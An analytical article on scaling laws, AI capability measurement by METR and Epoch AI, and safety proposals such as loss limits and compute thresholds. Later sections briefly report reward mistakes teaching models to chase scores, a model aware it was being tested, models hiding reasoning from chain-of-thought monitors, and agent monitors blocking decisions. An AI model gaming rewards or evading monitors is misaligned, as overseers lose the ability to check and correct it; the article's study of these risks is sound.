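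Most later improvements, by contrast, hardly changed the exponent. It stayed nearly the same when Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of the modern transformer with versions from around 2017, and it differed little between Adam and SGD. The gains also overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separately measured gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs, gave a factor of 21.7, but making the changes together gave only 7.9.

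Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size | 352 |
| Switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

The first two factors depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms. The change of rule also gives a growing multiplier, but with the architecture unchanged. That multiplier grows because the older rule moves further from the best split as compute increases.

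The transformer figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million parameters. Few people have tuned LSTMs for scaling, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the logarithmic gain is more secure than the factor of 352, because it still holds if the difference in exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller.

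If multipliers grow with compute, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with no new inventions along the way. All of them use mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of the network for each token and are assumed to give a constant twofold gain. Efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because each new model is larger, but it does not improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

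The measured gain from new methods also depends on the scale of the comparison, which matters for arguments that AI could improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead runs the 2026 methods with the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Both figures are correct, but only the second excludes the benefit of extra compute.

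### What counts as the same system

In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) asks when two systems should share an exponent, and treats the architecture and training procedure as a single system. Any comparison must also specify the task and how data, compute and other resources grow together. Wang cites experiments on models of the forces between atoms, where building the problem's symmetries into the architecture changed the exponents. An architecture suited to one task may therefore have no such advantage on another.

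In a simple model, the same data can produce different exponents depending on which parts of a task a system learns first. Suppose the task consists of many independent parts, and the kth most important part contributes an amount proportional to k^(−b) to the loss. A system that learns the parts in order of importance has an exponent of b − 1, as in the skills theory. Now suppose the system skips some parts, so that after learning N of them it has learned only about the N^ρ most important ones without a gap. Wang proves that the exponent can then lie anywhere from ρ(b − 1) to the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. For b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40, compared with 0.6 for learning in order.

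The experiments support including the training procedure in the definition, since the operator's gain stopped growing under the ordinary transformer's settings. A scaling law therefore describes a recipe for building models at every size, and two models with the same architecture can come from different recipes. The recipe also includes the supply of data. Chen and colleagues found that on fresh text, running a shared middle group once or twice worked best at every budget they tried. With ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, the best number of runs rose from about one to about seven as compute grew.

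A developer who changes the recipe can check whether the old exponent still applies by measuring the compute multiplier at several scales. If the multiplier stays constant, the developer only needs to refit the coefficient. The measurements have to be precise, because an exponent difference of 0.0055 changes the reducible loss by only 2.5 percent over a hundredfold range of compute.

Missing a change in the exponent causes a larger percentage error in forecasts of compute than in forecasts of loss. Suppose a developer correctly measures the growing design's loss at 10^20 FLOP but extrapolates to 10^25 with the ordinary transformer's exponent. If Chen and colleagues' curves hold that far, the developer will overestimate the reducible loss by 6 percent and the compute needed to reach the true loss by about 70 percent.

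## Are capability trends as dependable as loss laws?

A developer who keeps to one training recipe can forecast the loss of a much larger model to within a fraction of a percent, as the Marin team did. Forecasting test scores over the years also requires knowing how task performance depends on loss and how fast compute and training methods improve. Either of these can change while the loss law stays the same.

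### From loss to task performance

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic, for example, stayed near zero until the model had 13 billion parameters.

A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps involved either a multiple-choice grade or exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right.

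Suppose each answer is ten tokens long, and the loss on each token starts at 1 and halves whenever compute grows tenfold. The model then gets any one token right with probability e^(−loss), and all ten right, as exact match requires, with probability e^(−10 × loss).

| Compute | Loss per token | One token right | Whole answer right | Expected score out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
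| 10 | 0.500 | 61% | 0.7% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 78% | 8% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 54% | 107 |

The loss follows a perfect power law, but a researcher who tested only the two smallest models on 200 questions would see almost no correct answers and be surprised by the third model's score. Taking the logarithm of the exact-match score recovers the power law, provided the test has enough questions to measure very low scores. OpenAI similarly fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's result well.

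This explains some of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a working program needs all of it to run. The method also requires knowing the loss on the answers themselves. Michaud and colleagues showed with artificial tasks that this can't be inferred from the average loss over all text.

In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues described a further problem with multiple-choice tests, which is that the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 10 percent and a wrong one 12 percent gets the question wrong. If training raises these to 30 and 35 percent, the loss on the right answer falls a lot, but the model still gets the question wrong.

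In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed published results and found that task performance closely fit a linear relation to loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts of benchmark accuracy did better, but only over a short range of compute and with a fixed recipe. Some trends have also reversed. Larger models had been getting worse at a test of hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, until GPT-4 got nearly all of it right.

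### How METR and Epoch AI measure capability

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

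P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

where t is the length of the task and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model has a 50 percent chance. If α is 1, a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varies a lot between tasks of roughly that length. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model works on its own, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

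The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many existing benchmarks instead. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes how Epoch AI fits about 200 models and 50 benchmarks together with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the capability of the model and D_b the difficulty of the benchmark. The discrimination, α_b, sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a benchmark with α_b = 1, a score of 27 percent puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 88 percent puts it two units above, so the second model is three units more capable. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to place them all on one scale. Epoch AI sets that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

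METR uses the same equation, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty, which is why people compare the ECI with the logarithm of the time horizon. When the ECI rises linearly over time, the logarithm of the time horizon usually rises almost linearly too, so the horizon itself grows roughly exponentially.

### The acceleration of 2024

Neither measure involves compute, so a trend in them over time depends on how fast developers add compute and improve their methods. Suppose an index rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is actual compute times the multiplier from better methods. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the index rises 10 points a year. If growth slows to threefold a year, the index rises 4.8 points a year, although nothing about how networks learn has changed.

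That growth depends partly on money, because more revenue buys more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. The growth also depends on how developers divide the compute. A developer can raise reinforcement learning's share of spending from one percent to fifty only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecast that the recent pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizable.

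Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They used each curve to predict later results, and refitted the curves each time they added a data point. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months.

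On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the most accurate forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which they learn to do largely through reinforcement learning. They started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a separate analysis of the best score at each date, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's measure by 40 percent that October.

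The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so reward the model automatically. However, the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

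Testing curves on later data is the right method, and it makes a fairly strong case for some acceleration. Its cause and size are less certain. Epoch AI's table dates o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Developers also began using more compute to answer each question at around the same time. The growth rate before the break depends on the least certain scores. The 95 percent interval is 114.6 to 132.7 for the original GPT-4, compared with 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

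Curves that agree over six months can differ greatly later. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at tenfold a year. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon after three years would be about 420 hours (ten working weeks) at the older rate and 12,000 hours (about six working years) at the newer one. An error in a scaling exponent changes a forecast of total loss far less.

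### Measuring models near the limit of the tests

METR's tests can no longer be used to check such forecasts at the top of the range. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the original suite had 170 tasks: 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, and seven were research problems of at least eight hours. About 34 percent of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 stood.

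METR has since added longer tasks, but the models have caught up with them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or 20 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR thinks it could still use the suite to identify a much more capable model, but not to make precise comparisons or extrapolations.

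*Over eight months of progress in two* had used another method to predict the same model's time horizon. It converted the rise in its capability index into 2.86 doublings of the horizon, from 12 hours to 87. METR's result is compatible with both 20 and 87 hours, so it barely tests the prediction. Longer tasks would test it better, but few good programmers would leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. METR also pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, and Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000.

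Loss measurements have no such ceiling in practice. Researchers can evaluate any model on millions of tokens of fresh text, and better models get lower losses until they reach the floor.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

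The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without the newest models, the estimate was about 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

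METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, the rate would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI, instead of to 1.9. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company in proportion.

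Outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other developers go faster. These reasons are understandable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure. The figure of 1.9 comes from a clearer method, though METR lists ways it could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

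METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right about the cause, forecasting will get harder still, because the models being measured now help determine how fast the trend rises. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

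### Does capability have a unit?

Progress can be called exponential, or said to have doubled its pace, only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of capability. Lewis argues that no existing measure of capability meets this condition. Temperature scales do, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, even after converting both to Fahrenheit. Test scores reliably show only which model is better. Someone who answers six questions correctly on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but not 50 percent better.

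The same time-horizon measurements fit two different descriptions of AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, the step between them was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, the step was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, to Opus 4.5.

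The ECI has a similar problem, because its equation determines the size of each step. Suppose a model family scores 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent on one benchmark in four successive years. By Epoch AI's equation, with α_b = 1, the family gains one unit every year. If capability were proportional to the score, the gains would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would appear to slow. Lewis cites a comparison in which the standard curve and a nearly straight one fitted the benchmark data about equally well, explaining 86 and 87 percent of the variation.

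Lewis also doubts that progress accelerated in 2024. METR's short tasks are single steps, while the longer ones need many steps in a row, so the success rates of the steps multiply, as they do in exact-match scoring. If a model's success on each step rises from 96 to 98 percent, it gains two points on one-step tasks and 23 points on twenty-step tasks. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up once models moved on from the short tasks, and METR's curve bends at about that point. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones and mostly test reasoning, which the new models were good at. So the two measures might share a distortion rather than confirm each other.

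Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. The ECI's equation is supposed to correct for differences in discrimination, and it may have done so properly. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter, because both explanations predict no acceleration there. Lewis expects none because WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, and Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had not trained for it. One could fit the trend separately on tests of equal discrimination, but few tests cover both old and new models.

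The general objection has a good reply, part of which Lewis grants. Hours of human work are a real unit. METR measured the length of most tasks by timing people, without using any model's results, so nothing guaranteed that models' success would fall smoothly with the logarithm of that time. METR has also found exponential trends outside software, although METR (2026) warns that horizons in different fields differ by orders of magnitude. We can therefore say that the length of software tasks models complete half the time has grown exponentially, without needing a unit of general capability. Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold also avoid the objection, because the month in which a model first completes 40-hour tasks is the same on every scale.

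Lewis answers that the time people need may grow exponentially as problems get harder, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A less able person also seems to take some constant multiple of the time a more able person needs. METR's own engineers, for example, were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. If human times grow exponentially with difficulty, steady growth in AI ability would produce exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI can do, measured in human hours.

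I find no conflict between the two positions once the claims are specific enough.

The reply answers the objection for forecasts about particular kinds of tasks, but the objection still refutes the broader claim that AI in general is improving exponentially. The objection also makes METR's figure of 1.9 less reliable, because that figure depends on equal steps in an index.

### What a theory of learning could fix

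Lewis compares today's AI measurement with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between the points where their makers had matched them. Physicists alternately improved their instruments and their theory until they had a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

A theory of learning could help in some of the same ways. If it predicted the loss on each kind of problem from the training data and compute, researchers could calculate when exact-match scores would start to rise. They could also work out how each benchmark should respond to steady improvement, and so distinguish a real acceleration from a change in the tests. The theory is less certain to provide a natural unit of capability. Effective compute already has a true zero and meaningful ratios, but as Lewis points out, a model with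 ten times the effective compute is not necessarily ten times as capable.

Such a theory would still mostly not predict when capabilities will arrive. It could predict what a given amount of reinforcement learning would achieve, but not how much developers would decide to pay for or how quickly their competitors would follow. Those decisions helped change the pace of capability gains in 2024, when the loss laws gave no sign of a shift.

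## Which safety proposals depend on these regularities, and on which part of them?

More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually comes with greater ability, and greater ability makes new kinds of harm possible. Safety proposals use a measurement at one point in this chain to support conclusions about a later point. How much a better theory or a new training method would weaken a proposal depends on which links between those points the proposal relies on.

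### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, in the essay where he published OpenAI's losses, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would go past the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. He expects transformative new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's code, but doesn't know what they will be.

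OpenAI is already close to that range. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the older rate.

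The newer rate may not last. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, part of the drop comes from OpenAI catching up. Pachocki similarly attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

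A limit of this kind barely depends on the scaling laws, because an auditor can measure the finished model's loss. The laws help developers predict beforehand whether a planned run will reach the limit. A forecast as good as the Marin team's would be off by about 0.0014 at a loss of 0.70. If the exponent changed, developers would reach the limit earlier or later than planned, but the limit would still be 0.70.

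The floor matters more, because it determines how far apart successive limits should be. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, and that smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach it. Suppose the floor is 0.60 and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies. Lowering the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 then removes 24 percent of the reducible loss and takes 4.8 times the compute. If the floor is 0.40, the same step removes only 10 percent and takes 1.8 times the compute.

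### Kaplan's reply and the two sets of curves

According to 凤凰网, Pachocki favors loss because it summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own losses in return. He objects only to basing a limit on loss.

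The table gives some of both companies' figures, as 凤凰网 reports them. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only within a company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
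| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss barely changed, then another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141. Anthropic's figures include a smaller reversal, in which Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than the August internal model but also a higher score.

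Over long periods, scores rise as loss falls in both families, but the gain in scores for a given drop in loss varies. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as in the years before, while measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. Earlier, capability improved while loss barely changed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes the near-equal losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as a sign that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

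The disagreement depends largely on whether a base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, sets a ceiling on what later training can achieve. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as eliciting abilities already latent in the base model. If that is right, and the ceiling is not far above what developers have reached, then limiting loss would also limit ability, though with a delay. Nobody has measured where the ceiling is, but the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 shows that it can be at least 22 points above the first released model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems without crossing the loss limit.

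### Gaming the number

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure once it becomes a limit, as Goodhart's law suggests. They could end training with a different learning-rate schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of their training text drift away from the format of the test. Each of these can worsen the loss without weakening the final product. It would also cost developers almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, to get a lower score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

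Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never output the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every token that contains a Z. An auditor would notice that at once. A milder trick would be to halve all of a model's logits. In a choice between two tokens, this would lower a 99 percent probability for the right one to 91 percent and raise the loss on that token from 0.010 to 0.096, although the model would still prefer the same token. An auditor could undo this by rescaling the logits and measuring again. It is harder to tell whether a company is cheating or doing research when it changes its tokenizer or trains a model for something other than predicting the next token.

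We can't estimate the size of this problem from past curves, because the developers who produced them were trying to get the lowest loss they could. The Lucas critique of economic policy applies here almost unchanged.

Even when companies report honestly, their losses are hard to compare, because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. A model with a loss of 0.80 on tokens that average four characters has a loss of 0.20 per character, while one with a loss of 0.90 on tokens that average five characters has a loss of 0.18 per character and is the better predictor. This problem seems solvable. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text with permission and got 0.819, about the same as the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Where tokenizers differ, Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text. Larsen and colleagues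 think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

### Whether a limit would push developers toward riskier training

Kaplan's third drawback is that if pretraining were capped, developers would take smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps even moving next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a reward mistake in just one can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

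Kaplan offers automated alignment audits of four recent models as evidence that stronger bases are safer. A lower score means less misaligned behavior, and from the weakest base to the strongest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. The evidence is also weak because the four models have different bases, so it cannot show what happens when a developer keeps the base and adds reinforcement learning, which the limit would encourage.

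OpenAI is worried about the opposite danger. A stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it out, so chain-of-thought monitors have less of it to check. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding and agrees that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but answers that the monitoring models can get stronger along with the models they monitor. Neither side has data showing which risk is larger.

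Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices measured after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would wait some days before using a new model to build its successor. Measuring ability directly would address the weak link between loss and ability, although capability indices have problems with units and with tests that become too easy for models.

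Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, even in its simple form. They argue that obvious gaming would be noticed and the rules could be amended, and that missing the gains from later training makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit stood. If methods improved threefold a year and the limit lasted 18 months, the first run after it could have the effect of a sudden fivefold increase in compute, so they would also like to limit algorithmic research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, which would require no loss threshold.

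### Compute thresholds in law

Laws more often set thresholds on compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. A compute threshold has a practical advantage over a limit on loss, because a developer knows before a run starts roughly how much compute it will use. But using compute as a proxy for danger depends on two relationships, one between compute and loss and the other between loss and ability.

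In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. GPT-5, released that summer, was a clear exception to that assumption. Earlier GPT releases had each used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. But it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in *Transformer*.

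Kaplan's reply to Pachocki poses a more serious challenge to compute thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan explains that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. A company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Total compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it, but the size of a single training run no longer measures how capable the resulting model is.

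IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss some highly capable models. He said it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most.

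A lower threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, would help for only a limited time. If the compute needed to reach a given loss falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and fall below the threshold about a month later. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the model will reach the threshold after one year. This could happen without any change in the exponents, because lower coefficients alone allow models with lower and lower loss to be trained under a fixed threshold. Most inventions in deep learning have lowered the coefficients.

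However, in a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure allows for the possibility that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that recent improvements have cut the requirement for such a model about threefold, to roughly 10^26. If so, the American thresholds still cover the strongest models, or nearly do, but with no margin left.

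A compute threshold can also be less accurate for legal purposes than for forecasting. It works as long as few dangerous models fall below it, even if compute doesn't rank models correctly, because including some harmless models creates little more than paperwork. Lawmakers can also provide for exceptions. The European Commission can change the figure of 10^25 and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. If compute becomes a poor guide to which models are dangerous, the Commission can adjust after some delay, whereas a law with a fixed number would need amending each time.

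International agreements have less room for error, because many would rely on counting chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. A run of the same length would take about 20,000 chips at 10^26 FLOP and 2,000 at 10^25, and a cluster of 2,000 chips is much easier to hide. BackslashN points to Plan A, which would have developers publish their algorithmic advances and assumes that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption becomes less likely to hold each time a new method reduces the size of cluster needed.

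### Forecasts of rare behavior

Some dangerous behavior is too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 decisions would have a 98 percent chance of finding none that would be blocked. If it found none, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3 percent, or three million in a billion.

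In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, including Kaplan, published a method for forecasting such behavior from a small sample. For each test query, they estimated the probability p that the model would respond in the harmful way, rather than waiting for it to do so. When the harmful response is one specific output, p can be computed from the model's token probabilities even when it is tiny. They then looked at how the largest values of p grew as they added queries.

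They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score fell roughly in a straight line as the score increased. Extrapolating that line to the point where the share is one in n gives the highest score to expect among n queries. Written in terms of the probability, this becomes

−log p_max ∝ n^(−k)

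where p_max is the probability for the worst query and k depends on the slope of the line. It is a power law, but in the number of queries put to one finished model, and it doesn't involve the size of the model or the amount of training.

As an invented example, let k be 0.2, and let the worst of 1,000 test queries produce the harmful answer once in 22,000 attempts.

| Queries | −log p for the worst query | Chance of the harmful answer |
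|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 1 in 550 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

The developer would probably never see the behavior in the test, but after release some users would ask questions that produced it fairly often. The forecast depends strongly on k. At a million queries, the chance is 3 percent if k is 0.15 and 17 percent if k is 0.25.

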